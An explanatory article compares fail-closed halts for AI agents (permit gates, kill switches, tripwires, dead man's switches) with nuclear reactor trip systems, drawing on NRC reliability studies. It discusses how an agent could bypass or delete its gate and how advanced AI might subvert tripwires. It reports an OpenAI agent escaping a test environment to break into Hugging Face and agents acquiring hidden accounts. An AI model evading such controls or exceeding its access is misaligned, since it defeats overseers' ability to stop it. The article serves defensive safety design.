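# AI systems built to halt when their safety components are removed, and the comparison with nuclear reactor shutdown systems

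## What it means for a system to halt without its safety components

Some machines stop running if their safety equipment is removed or fails. Nuclear reactors are the best documented example, and several proposals apply the same principle to the software around an AI model, the chips it runs on, and the model itself. Most AI safeguards do not work this way. Developers add a filter, a monitor or an approval step to a system that can run without it, so removing the safeguard leaves a working system.

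Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and somebody deletes the gate, a separate program that stood between the agent and everything it could affect. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as sending an email or calling a payment service. Before each payment, the agent's program sent the gate a request, and the gate checked it against the company's rules and approved or refused it. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind.

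If the gate doesn't answer a request to approve a payment, a fail-open program makes the payment anyway, while a fail-closed program treats the missing answer as a refusal. Dobrin and Chmiel call for fail-closed behavior at two levels. A single action fails if the gate is unreachable, returns an error, or sends a reply that the program cannot read or whose signature is invalid. The agent itself will not start if the gate is absent or fails its self-check, and it stops taking consequential actions if the gate disappears while the agent is running. They call this "no kernel, no agent", where the kernel is the gate. The second level matters because an agent whose actions are refused is still running and may find a route to the payment service that bypasses the gate.

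A safety component is a part whose job is to prevent harm, such as the gate, the refusals trained into the model, or a monitor that reads the agent's output. A fail-safe design is one in which the failure or loss of a part leaves the system in its safe state, the condition it must reach and then keep. For the invoice agent, the safe state is "no further payments", which does not require switching off the model. Security engineers use "fail safe" more narrowly. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, *fail safe* describes a shutdown that prevents damage but may compromise security, while *fail secure* describes one that preserves security but may do damage. An electric lock that opens in a power cut is suitable for a fire exit but would leave a vault unsecured.

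The gate's approval is a permit, a signal the system must keep receiving in order to run. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the gate issues a token for each action, which expires and which the agent can use only once. A heartbeat is a weaker signal, sent at fixed intervals to show that a component is running. A gate that approved everything because of a fault would still send its heartbeat on time.

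Reactor engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip, or a scram, and an agent trips when losing its permit stops it. If the network drops for ten minutes and payments stop although nothing is wrong, that is a false, or spurious, trip. If the gate is gone and payments continue, that is a missed trip. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Dobrin and Chmiel's agent tolerates a short loss of contact before it halts, and a longer tolerance means fewer false trips but lets the agent run longer without its gate. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that an attacker who floods the gate with traffic can cause an outage.

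A bypass is any deliberate disabling of a protective function, whether by an engineer turning the gate off for an upgrade or by an intruder. Voting logic is the rule for how many channels must agree before a trip. Dobrin and Chmiel place four checkpoints in front of their gate, and any one of them can block an action, so the rule is one out of four. All four rely on the gate behind them, so if the gate began to approve everything, they would all let every action through. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software or hardware is running, and it lets the operator check that the gate in use is the one the developers released.

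All of this assumes, as Dobrin and Chmiel state, that the operator can trust the host machine and the network around the agent. The settings that make the agent's operation depend on the gate's are part of that trusted environment, so an agent with administrator's rights over the host could presumably delete both the settings and the gate.

### Four ways to stop a system

Writers on AI use "kill switch" for several mechanisms that behave quite differently once the gate has gone and nobody has noticed.

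| Mechanism | What stops the system | If the gate disappears unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A person sees trouble and gives the order | The agent keeps running |
| Tripwire | A monitor detects a sign that its designers specified | The agent keeps running, unless the missing gate is one of the signs |
| Dead man's switch | Nobody confirms in time that all is well | The agent keeps running for as long as somebody keeps confirming |
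| Permit from the safety component | The component's signal ceases | The agent stops |

A kill switch lets someone order a system to stop, but its weakness is that it depends on that person. Arnold and Scheutz made this point in *The "big red button" is too late* about a group of research proposals for emergency buttons. The proposals concentrated on keeping a robot or program from interfering with its button, and left open how anyone would find out early enough that it was time to press it. Ariel Parnes of the firm Mitiga later raised a similar objection when the security company CrowdStrike began selling a kill switch for AI agents. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Parnes said that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

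A tripwire removes the person from the loop. It is a monitored condition whose occurrence triggers a halt or an alarm, and it works only for conditions that somebody thought of beforehand. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that the designers may not know what to look for, or how, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection. There is a plainer problem too. A tripwire that has seen nothing and a tripwire that someone has disconnected produce the same silence. (In policy writing the word has another sense. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a level of AI capability at which a developer's prior commitments take effect, which is a matter of promises and involves no automatic stop.)

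A dead man's switch reverses the default by stopping the system unless someone acts. The anonymous forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes a simple version in which a mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of AI chips unless a human operator resets it. But the timer registers only whether the operator turned up, so an operator who resets it every morning out of habit will keep the invoice agent running for months after the gate has gone.

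Requiring a continuous permit from the safety component closes that gap, because the system halts if the component is removed and its signal stops. This method also has the narrowest coverage of the four. It will not halt an agent that does harm with the gate's approval, or one whose gate is present but faulty, unless the self-check catches the fault. A careful operator would want some of the other methods as well.

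Real proposals do not always fit into one row. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests building every data-centre chip to stop unless it receives a keep-alive message from "the authorities" each minute. Hall describes this as a kill switch in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, but it is closer to a dead man's switch with an institution as the operator. It would be a permit in the strict sense only if the authority withheld the message whenever the safety equipment was missing.

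### Why a seal does not stop anything

Deleting a gate is a form of tampering, and hardware engineers have long distinguished between making tampering difficult, reacting to it and recording it. Weingart's 2000 survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, compares a tamper-resistant device to a bank vault, whose steel slows a thief down. A tamper-responding device is more like a burglar alarm, detecting the intrusion and acting on it, for example by erasing the secret keys it holds. A tamper-evident device only keeps a trace, such as white paint that bleeds red when scratched. Weingart points out that the trace is useless unless someone inspects it.

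Dobrin and Chmiel's gate combines halting with tamper detection. The agent stops if the gate is deleted, but may well carry on if the gate is replaced with an altered copy that still holds its signing key. A background process compares the running program with the operator's signed record of the released version and raises an alert if they differ. A signed log also lets an outsider work out what each decision should have been. Both measures are very good seals, but they reveal tampering without stopping the agent. To make it halt, the operator would have to block the permit whenever the alert is raised.

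A system can also respond to tampering without halting. Erasing a key stops a device only if the device needs the key to run, and an attacker may act before the erasure is complete. Weingart describes shaped explosive charges that could disable the erasing circuit before it had cleared the memory. Anderson and Kuhn observed in *Tamper Resistance* that a service engineer could disable the tamper protection in a bank's security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks responded by watching the room and controlling visits. A module that could not run without its tamper circuit would have stopped working after the first visit, prompting someone to investigate.

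### The parts of a deployed AI system

Who can bypass the halt depends on which part of the system contains it. The central part is the weights, the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Trained refusals are in the weights, so removing them requires training the model further or editing the numbers.

An ordinary program around the weights supplies the model with text, reads its output and carries out the chosen actions. Monitors inspect the text or the actions, and some of them run inside that same program. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that this placement is the basic mistake in current practice, because code running in the agent's process can overwrite a filter in the same process. They therefore insist on a separate process. Even a separate process offers no protection against someone who copies the weights and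 writes a new program with no gate in it.

Tools and credentials connect the agent to the world, such as a payment service and the password or key it accepts. They are a good place for a halt, because withdrawing the credential stops payments even if the model keeps running. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, with permissions for its task only, and sending its calls through a gateway that can inspect them. No control at this point can recall an instruction that has already been sent. As Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out, stopping the agent may not cancel a payment, and the business still has to find out whether it was pending or complete.

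The last level is the chips and the data centre that powers and connects them. A halt mechanism at this level works whatever software the machine is running, but it covers only chips that have it.

### How the idea reached AI

The automatic stop, or tripwire, entered discussions of AI safety largely through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on controlling machines far more intelligent than people. A chapter summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists his three kinds of tripwire. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of confinement, ability tripwires detect unexpected skills, and content tripwires detect suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, such as in how it represents its goals. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, but he doubted them because an advanced AI might subvert them and developers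 might lose patience with repeated interruptions to their work. In the online discussion of Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 13*, one participant proposed limiting what an AI may learn and added that tripwires must terminate the AI if it got past those limits. This is close to the principle of halting when safety components are removed, since the trigger is the loss of another safeguard.

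Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated tripwires more as an engineering problem. They separated semantic tripwires, which refer to the content of the AI's plans (it intends to deceive its developers), from technical ones, which refer only to how it executes (it has modified its own code). They thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody yet knew what algorithms such an AI would use. They shared both of Bostrom's worries, and warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect". To protect tripwires from the AI itself, they proposed internal security boundaries that would stop it from reaching them or learning what they were. These boundaries do not make the AI depend on its tripwires, so it would keep running if a developer disconnected one.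 Alexey Turchin drew more on the nuclear industry and modelled a whole containment scheme on reactor safety.

The forum post on dead-switches is the most direct plea for reversing the default, and its comment section contains most of the standard objections. Its best argument is that investors and executives who expect their systems to behave have little reason to oppose a switch they expect never to fire. Its example is less reassuring, because the switch shuts down processing only if nobody resets it within a week, so an AI that took over its own controls could keep running for most of that week.

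One commenter replied that a superintelligence would easily subvert such a device. The post's author agreed but defended it for the weaker systems that come first, arguing that current AI cannot hide all its deception. Another commenter worried that a trusted handler could threaten to let the switch fire and so blackmail an AI that wanted to keep existing. The author accepted the point and said only that workarounds exist, depending on the set-up.

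The most serious objection was that a physical switch stops only the hardware that has one, so the model must never be copied elsewhere. The commenter thought that anyone able to guarantee this had probably solved alignment (the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend) and no longer needed the switch. The author answered that cutting off 60% of the chips behind ChatGPT would make the model "dumber instantly". This looks wrong, because companies serve a popular model as many separate copies. Losing some machines mostly means that fewer people get an answer, while the surviving copies are as capable as before. But the objection is also too strong, because keeping a model file from leaving a building is a hard security problem that a company could solve without knowing anything about the model's aims.

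Interest in AI kill switches revived in the summer of 2026. IT Brew reports that two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall and Scribner (2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*) both wrote about kill switches in September. By October, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) was advising organisations to plan for the disruption if somebody used one.

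Nearly all of this concerned switches that a person must decide to pull. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that incentives are the problem, because a company that shuts its system down loses business and falls behind. A permit takes that decision away from whoever is on duty, since stopping requires no action. The same commercial pressure still affects whether the company installs the permit at all and how readily it grants a bypass after the first few false trips.

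## How a nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its protection is lost

In most nuclear reactors, the permit to keep running is an electric current. A reactor makes heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so the reaction slows as the rods move into the core and stops when they are all the way in. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic latches powered by the current hold the rods up. If the current stops for any reason, the rods drop under their own weight and the chain reaction stops within seconds.

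The reactor protection system controls this current. Eide, Beck and colleagues describe the version in American plants built by Westinghouse in *Reliability Study* (1998), which they wrote for the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC wanted to check the assumed reliability of these systems against their operating record.

### From the sensor to the falling rods

If a fault begins to pull control rods out of a Westinghouse reactor at full power, the core produces more heat, which makes the cooling water expand and raises its pressure. Several automatic shutdowns, called trips, protect against this, including one triggered by high pressure. In a plant with four cooling loops, the pressure trip works as follows.

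1. Four sensors measure the pressure in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water from boiling. Each sensor belongs to a separate channel, a chain of instruments with its own electronics.
2. In each channel, a switch called a bistable compares the reading with the setpoint, the pressure at which the designers want a trip. The bistable changes state when the reading reaches the setpoint.
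3. Each bistable operates a relay in each of two logic trains, A and B. The trains are duplicates, and both receive the results of all four channels.
4. A logic card in each train checks whether at least two of the four relays have operated. Requiring two prevents a single faulty sensor from stopping the plant.
5. If two have operated, the train's driver card cuts the current to a coil in a trip breaker, a heavy switch on the power line to the rods. The coil was holding the breaker closed, so the breaker opens.
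6. Train A opens one breaker and train B opens the other. Both breakers are on the same line, so either one cuts the power to every rod. The latches release, and 40 to 60 clusters of rods fall into the core.

A trip therefore needs two channels to agree but only one breaker to open, so a single bad sensor cannot cause a false trip, and the reactor still trips if one breaker jams.

High pressure is one of 16 trip signals that Eide and colleagues list. Others respond to a high or fast-changing neutron count, low coolant flow, loss of voltage to the coolant pumps, low water in the steam generators, or a turbine that has stopped. In any upset that requires a trip, at least three measured quantities can generally start one, so the plant does not depend on a single trigger.

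### Why a cut wire has the same effect as a trip signal

The breaker trips open when its coil loses current. This happens whether a driver card cuts the current in response to high pressure, a fuse blows or a cable is severed, so nobody has to notice the damage or work out its cause.

But this is true of only some of the wires. Each breaker also has a shunt coil, which normally carries no current and opens the breaker when current flows through it. The driver card's trip signal switches the shunt coil on and the holding coil off at the same moment, and either change is enough to open the breaker. If somebody cuts the wire to the shunt coil, the breaker stays closed but loses one of its two ways of opening.

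| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The rod drives lose power | The rods drop |
| The wire to a breaker's holding coil breaks | The breaker opens and the rods drop |
| The relays for one channel lose power | The channel counts as one of the two votes needed, and the reactor keeps running |
| The wire to a breaker's shunt coil breaks | No visible change, but the breaker has one way of opening instead of two |
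| A driver card sticks with its output on | No visible change, but its breaker will not open automatically |

Sensors fail safely in some cases but not others. An instrument that loses power usually reads low. A low reading trips a channel that guards against low pressure, but it leaves a channel that guards against high pressure unable to respond. Operators compare the channels every 12 hours, and Eide and colleagues note that this check reveals gross sensor failures and drift.

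The stuck driver card resembles the faulty gate that approves every payment, because it keeps sending its signal when it should stop. Fail-safe design does not protect against this fault, or against a technician who connects a battery directly to the holding coil.

Eide and colleagues classified equipment failures by whether they impaired protection. In their scheme, a breaker that opens by itself is a fail-safe failure, because the reactor stops, while one that stays closed after a valid trip signal is a non-fail-safe failure. Their reliability figures count only failures that impaired protection, so they don't measure how often a plant shut down unnecessarily.

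### How a boiling water reactor pushes its rods in

In a boiling water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel. The equipment that dries the steam occupies the space above the core, so the control rods enter from below. Gravity would pull them out, so a scram has to use stored energy to push them up.

Each rod has a hydraulic control unit with an accumulator, a tank that holds water under gas pressure. Air pressure keeps the unit's scram valves shut, and small electrically powered pilot valves keep the air in. When the protection system cuts the current, the pilot valves release the air and the scram valves open. Water from the accumulator then drives a piston and the rod upward. The water displaced from the other side of the piston flows into a set of pipes called the scram discharge volume, which must be empty beforehand.

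The electrical part of a boiling water reactor's shutdown system follows the same principle as the pressurised water reactor's, and losing either the current or the air pressure starts a scram. The mechanical part depends on more conditions, because a hydraulic scram needs a charged accumulator, valves that move freely and an empty discharge volume, as well as the clear path that a falling rod needs. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* attributes about a third of the estimated failure probability of one such system to the hydraulic control units.

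### What the US design criteria require

Fail-safe behaviour became part of the US licensing rules when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. The criteria are minimum requirements for water-cooled plants, and the current text is Appendix A to Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*.

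Criterion 23 requires the protection system to "fail into a safe state or into a state demonstrated to be acceptable" if it is disconnected, loses its energy supply, or meets conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. Its examples of lost energy include electric power and instrument air, the two supplies whose loss starts a scram in a boiling water reactor.

The second half of the quotation allows a designer to choose another state and show that it is acceptable, so Criterion 23 does not require every protective device to switch off, or the reactor to stop, whenever a part is missing. In the Westinghouse design, the reactor can keep running with one channel out of action because the remaining channels can still trip it.

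The neighbouring criteria cover what a fail-safe state alone cannot provide:

- Criterion 20 requires the system to start a shutdown automatically when an upset threatens the fuel's design limits, and to detect accidents and start the equipment that deals with them.
- Criterion 21 rules out any single failure that would remove the protection. Taking one channel out of service must also leave the required redundancy, unless the operator can show adequate reliability in another way. Operators must be able to test the channels separately while the reactor runs.
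- Criterion 22 requires independence, so that an earthquake, an accident or ordinary maintenance does not disable redundant channels together. Designers must use different types of component, or measure different quantities, as far as is practical.
- Criterion 24 separates the protection system from the ordinary controls. If the two share a part and that part fails, the plant must still have a protection system that meets all the requirements.
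- Criterion 26 requires two independent means of controlling the reaction, based on different design principles. One must use control rods. In a pressurised water reactor, the other is usually boron, a neutron absorber that operators dissolve in the cooling water.

A system designed to meet only criterion 23 would stop when somebody unplugs it, but it might still fail to stop when its sensors share a fault or when the equipment it supervises can interfere with it. Of the six criteria, current AI agents are probably furthest from meeting criterion 24, given Dobrin and Chmiel's complaint about filters that run in the same process as the agent.

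The introduction to the criteria also lists several matters that the regulator had not yet settled, including the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" (common-cause failure). That wording was still in force in June 2026.

### What the trip does not do

Control rods are safety equipment, but withdrawing one speeds up the reaction because it removes an absorber from the core. The reactor then stops only if the extra power pushes some measurement past its setpoint and the protection system responds. Designers planned for this case separately, and criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits if a single fault accidentally withdraws rods. People sometimes describe a reactor as a machine that stops when its safety equipment is taken away, but in the case of the rods, only the loss of the current that holds them has this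 effect.

A reactor still produces heat after a trip, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing energy once the chain reaction has ended. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7% of full power. A large reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after a trip, and more than 10 a day later. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted over the following days, after the tsunami had knocked out power to their cooling systems.

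The pumps that remove decay heat need power, so losing power is dangerous. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires duplication. Criteria 34 and 35 require systems that remove decay heat and cool the core in an emergency. These systems must still work after a single failure, whether the power comes from the grid or from the plant's own generators. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent connections to the grid as well as on-site supplies, including batteries. One of the grid connections must be available within seconds of an accident that drains the cooling water.

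A separate rule, section 50.63, covers station blackout, in which a plant loses alternating current from both the grid and its emergency generators. The plant must keep its core cool for a specified time, which depends on how many emergency power sources it has, how reliable they are, how often the grid is likely to fail and how long repairs would take. This requirement does not resemble a permit, because the regulator accepts that the cooling could fail if enough supplies failed together, and requires the operator to make that unlikely.

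For many AI systems, the equivalent of decay heat may be small. Stopping the invoice agent leaves some payments half-finished, but they do not get worse by the hour. An AI that runs a power grid or a hospital ward would be a harder case because the process it controls continues after the AI stops.

Reactors also have a protection that works without a trip. Criterion 11 requires inherent feedback, which means the core's own physics must counteract a rapid rise in the reaction while the reactor operates at power. Uranium in hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, and hotter water is less dense, so it is worse at slowing neutrons to the speed at which they split atoms most easily. Both effects weaken the reaction. They need no sensor, wire or power supply, and nobody can disconnect them without redesigning the core. The reactor at Chernobyl lacked this property at low power.

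Inherent feedback is more robust than a trip, but it only limits a power surge, and the reactor may then settle at a new power level and keep running. A trip ends the chain reaction but depends on many pieces of equipment that can break. Most proposals for halting AI systems are closer to a trip because they put equipment around the model. A model whose abilities depended on its trained refusals would have something more like inherent feedback.

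### Two reactors that did not stop as designed

In the 1960s, engineers thought redundancy had largely solved the problem of reactors failing to trip. Eide and colleagues report that the engineers put the chance of an upset without a working scram below one in a million per year, and left such events out of the accidents a plant had to withstand. In 1969 the regulator's advisory committee on reactor safeguards objected that common-cause failures might make the systems less reliable than that. By 1973 a government report had estimated that the protection system would fail about 7 times in 100,000 demands. A second report in 1978 gave a range of 1 to 10 in 100,000 and recommended planning for 3 in 100,000.

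Two incidents then showed how such a failure could happen. In June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, ordered a scram during a routine shutdown, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go fully in. The rods stopped partway because the discharge volume had too little room for the water leaving the drives. Part of it had not drained, and its level instruments had not detected the remaining water. The operators repeated the scram, and all the rods were in after about 15 minutes, with no damage to the core.

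The electrical side of the system worked as designed. The valves lost their current and opened, but the rods still did not move far enough. A fail-safe signal works only if the machinery it releases also works, and at Browns Ferry one blocked drain affected dozens of rods that were supposed to be independent. The blockage also defeated the operators' manual scram, which uses the same pipes.

At Salem Unit 1, a pressurised water reactor in New Jersey, the trip breakers failed twice within a week in February 1983, both times at low power. Each time, the protection system detected the problem and cut the current to the holding coils, but neither breaker opened, and operators stopped the reactor by hand. Nobody recognised the first failure until the investigation of the second, because an operator had pressed the manual trip at almost the same moment and the reactor had stopped as expected.

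Salem's manual trip worked because it also sent current through the shunt coils, which the automatic signal in Westinghouse plants did not use at the time. The fail-safe part had stuck, so the shutdown depended on a part that needs power to act. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* lists dirt, wear and lack of lubrication among the breaker problems of the early 1980s. Two breakers of the same type, with the same maintenance, can easily share all three.

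After Salem, the NRC had plants connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils too, and maintenance improved. Each coil now partly backs up the other. A power failure disables the shunt coil but releases the holding coil, and a stuck holding mechanism may still give way when the shunt coil acts. A designer of an AI halt might reasonably conclude that loss of signal should not be its only trigger.

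The incidents also helped to bring about a rule on backup equipment, section 50.62, which the NRC published in June 1984. It concerns anticipated transients without scram, meaning upsets that a plant should expect during its life, followed by a failure of the trip. The requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations depend on the type of reactor:

- Every pressurised water reactor must have equipment that starts the auxiliary water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine if the trip seems to have failed.
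- Those built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox must also have a second scram system that cuts the power to the rods.
- Boiling water reactors must have a second way of releasing the air that holds the scram valves shut, and a system that injects a boron solution into the vessel. They must also stop their recirculation pumps automatically. With less water flowing, more steam forms in the core and inherent feedback weakens the reaction.

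The backup must be diverse, meaning it works differently from the normal trip system, so a third identical breaker would not qualify. It must also be independent of that system from the sensor's output to the device that finally acts. The two systems may still share sensors under the rule, so a sensor fault could affect both. The rule does not require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants, whose backup keeps heat flowing out of the core without inserting rods.

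### How often the trip would fail

The NRC's studies after Salem give the best available measurement of how reliable this kind of shutdown is. They measure unavailability, the probability that a reactor fails to trip when an upset requires it.

Counting failures of the whole shutdown system gives little information about its reliability. Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips from 1984 to 1995, and the system worked every time, but this does not prove that its failure probability is zero. Eide and colleagues used a standard statistical method that treats a clean record as half a failure, which gives 0.5 ÷ 1,846, or about 1 in 3,700. They considered this estimate too pessimistic. It mostly reflects the small number of trips, and the system could have been a hundred times more reliable and produced the same data.

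The team therefore studied failures of the system's individual parts. Engineers with plant experience reviewed about 15,000 records from two reporting databases and judged whether each failure was complete and whether it had impaired protection. To calculate each part's probability of failure, the team divided its number of failures by the number of times it had to work, which they estimated from unplanned trips and the schedule of routine tests. They then combined these probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with "the protection system fails" and branches down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it.

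In the Westinghouse tree, the system fails if neither breaker opens, if neither logic train acts, if at least three of the four channels fail, or if ten or more rod clusters do not drop. The threshold of ten clusters is a judgement. Some earlier analyses counted two or three stuck clusters as a failure. A study of one reactor found that it would still shut down in most upsets with 25 clusters stuck.

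Two later parts of the same series covered the General Electric and Combustion Engineering designs. The table gives average estimates in failures per million demands.

| Design | Years of data | Automatic trip only | With manual trip as backup | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, older analog channels | 1984–1995 | 22 | 5.5 | about 95% |
| Westinghouse, digital channels | 1984–1995 | 20 | 4.5 | similar |
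| General Electric, boiling water | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | 2.6 | nearly 100% |
| Combustion Engineering, four versions | 1984–1998 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 | about 99% |

The automatic Westinghouse figure is about 1 in 45,000, and the General Electric figure about 1 in 170,000. This ranking is uncertain because the 90% ranges overlap, running from 5.8 to 57 failures per million for the older Westinghouse design and from 1.8 to 14 for General Electric. The estimates also depend on some guesses. The General Electric study had no failure data for a set of backup scram valves that may matter a good deal, so Idaho National Laboratory assumed that they fail like the main ones and recommended checking this assumption.

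The last column is the most useful for anyone designing a halt. Coincidences between unrelated faults hardly matter in any of these systems. Suppose each of two driver cards fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are unrelated, both cards fail together once in a million demands. If just one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both cards, they fail together about once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often. Adding a third identical card would do little to protect against the shared cause.

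This is close to what the Westinghouse study found. A joint failure of the two driver cards accounted for 46% of the total, or about 1 in 100,000 demands. The trip breakers, which had caused the trouble at Salem, had fallen to 7%. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but the reactor was shut down at the time and staff found the fault before it restarted. The manufacturer later changed the card's design, but the pair was still the weakest point in the model.

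Manual trips helped most where they bypassed the shared part. In Westinghouse plants, the operator's signal does not pass through the driver cards, and including it reduced the estimated failure probability by about 75%. The reduction was about 55% for General Electric plants, where the manual signal depends on the same relays and pilot valves, and ranged from 13% to 78% across the Combustion Engineering versions. The General Electric and Combustion Engineering figures assume that an operator fails to act 1 time in 100, which seems optimistic for someone who must quickly recognise a rare emergency.

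Idaho National Laboratory attributed 80% of joint failures across all the manufacturers to normal wear or to parts that had drifted out of specification, 7% to design and manufacturing, and 6% to human error. Most of these failures left the parts degraded but still working. In 1984, all the pilot valves at one General Electric plant were found to contain an unsuitable seat material, a fault that adding more of the same valves would not have fixed.

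People kept such faults from becoming missed trips mainly by finding them first. In the Combustion Engineering plants, staff discovered nearly all the failures during tests or routine tours, and real trips revealed only two. Idaho National Laboratory similarly credits a requirement to test a tenth of the control rods in General Electric plants every four months, because the valve problems developed slowly enough for those tests to catch them.

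## Deciding what the halt must do

A reactor trip has one job, to end the chain reaction, and other equipment deals with the decay heat. "Halt the AI" is much vaguer. It can mean anything from refusing one payment to cutting off a building's electricity, and a designer has to decide which before choosing what should trigger it. That decision depends on how much the halt stops and what condition it leaves behind.

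### Six halts, from one action to a whole building

The table lists the main options in order of reach. The times are rough estimates for an operator who prepared the halt in advance and controls the equipment.

| Halt | What it stops | What it leaves running | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next action | One payment, email or command | The agent, which can try something else | Before the action happens |
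| Stop the agent's process | The agent's own program | Other programs it launched, and requests it has already sent | About a second |
| Revoke its credentials | Everything that needs those passwords or keys | The agent, and any access that its operator doesn't know about | Seconds, or an hour or so if services honour tokens they have already issued |
| Cut network access | Contact with the outside world | Programs on the same machine, and anything the agent started elsewhere | Seconds |
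| Stop all copies of the model | Every product and agent the developer runs on that model | Copies on other people's machines | Minutes to hours |
| Cut the power | Every computer on that supply | Copies in other buildings | Seconds at the machines, much longer at the grid if the site has backup power |

The narrow halts are fast and cause little disruption, so an operator can tolerate a few false trips. The wide ones also stop people who were doing nothing wrong, and an operator has to use one when its records don't allow a more selective halt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping machines, gives a recent example. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global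 access did not return until 1 July.

A halt in the wrong place can also fail to stop the cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents only four days later.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), ranks similar measures and gives a reason each might fail. Revoking credentials fails if the agent holds accounts that no human knows about, and the paper reports that agents in testing have already acquired and used such accounts. Shutting down the model fails if copies are running on machines the developer does not control. Forcing network companies to disconnect a site requires reaching many private firms, and it fails if even one connection is missed.

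For the invoice agent, the first and third halts in the table work well together. The gate can block individual payments and also be the only source of a payment key that lasts only a few minutes. If somebody deletes the gate, the key expires without anyone having to revoke it.

### Why a stopped model may not be a safe state

Stopping even a simple machine can cause harm. Perez compares four kinds of stop, beginning with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and doing so is generally safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. A chemical plant is harder to stop because operators have to shut down its equipment in sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects others on the network. Perez puts AI agents in a fourth class, in which many parties share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may work around the attempt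 to halt it.

When an AI agent halts, tasks it started may continue, and people may still need the work it was doing. It may have scheduled a program to run at midnight, which the operating system will start whether or not the agent still exists. It may have handed part of its task to another agent on another company's servers. If a hospital uses a model to adjust drug doses, somebody has to work out each patient's next dose after the model stops.

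Suppose the invoice agent has 40 invoices to pay and its gate disappears while it is working on the 18th. The payment service has confirmed the first 17. The agent has sent the instruction for the 18th but has not received a reply, and it has not started on the other 22. Earlier in the run, it launched a small program that resends any failed payment.

Refusing further actions protects the 22 invoices that the agent has not reached, but does nothing about the 18th. Stopping the agent's process doesn't help with the 18th either, and may erase the only note that this payment was under way. The resending program is a separate process with its own copy of the payment key, so it keeps running. If the payment service was just slow to answer, this program may pay the 18th supplier twice. Revoking the key stops both programs, but may also lock out the staff who need to find out what happened, unless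 they have a separate key that can look up payments but not make them.

Restarting is just as awkward. An agent that starts again from the top of the list will pay 17 suppliers twice, and perhaps an 18th. Resuming at the 18th invoice risks paying it twice, and skipping to the 19th risks leaving the 18th unpaid. Only the payment service's records, not the agent's, show whether the 18th payment went through.

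The standard remedy in software engineering is for the agent's program to give each payment a unique number and write it to a log outside the agent before sending the payment instruction. The payment service rejects a second instruction with the same number, so resending is harmless. After a halt, staff can look up the 18th payment by its number.

The designer can now replace "no further payments" with three more exact requirements. After the halt, neither the agent nor anything it launched must be able to start a payment. Every payment already sent must have a number that staff can check. Somebody must have a list of the 22 unpaid invoices with their due dates, since a supplier who goes unpaid for a month may stop delivering. The halt can achieve only the first requirement by itself, and the other two depend on work done before anything went wrong.

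When the agent halts partway through a payment, it is better to leave the last step to the payment service, which can complete or reject the instruction without the agent. Letting the agent finish the payment would mean acting without the gate, which is the condition the halt exists to prevent. An agent allowed to finish what it had begun might also never stop, because it could always count some task as unfinished.

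### Handing control to something simpler

Some systems become unsafe when their controller stops. A pendulum balanced upright falls over, and a driverless car at speed still needs something to steer it to the roadside. In such systems, the halt can instead pass control to a simpler controller that the designers trust.

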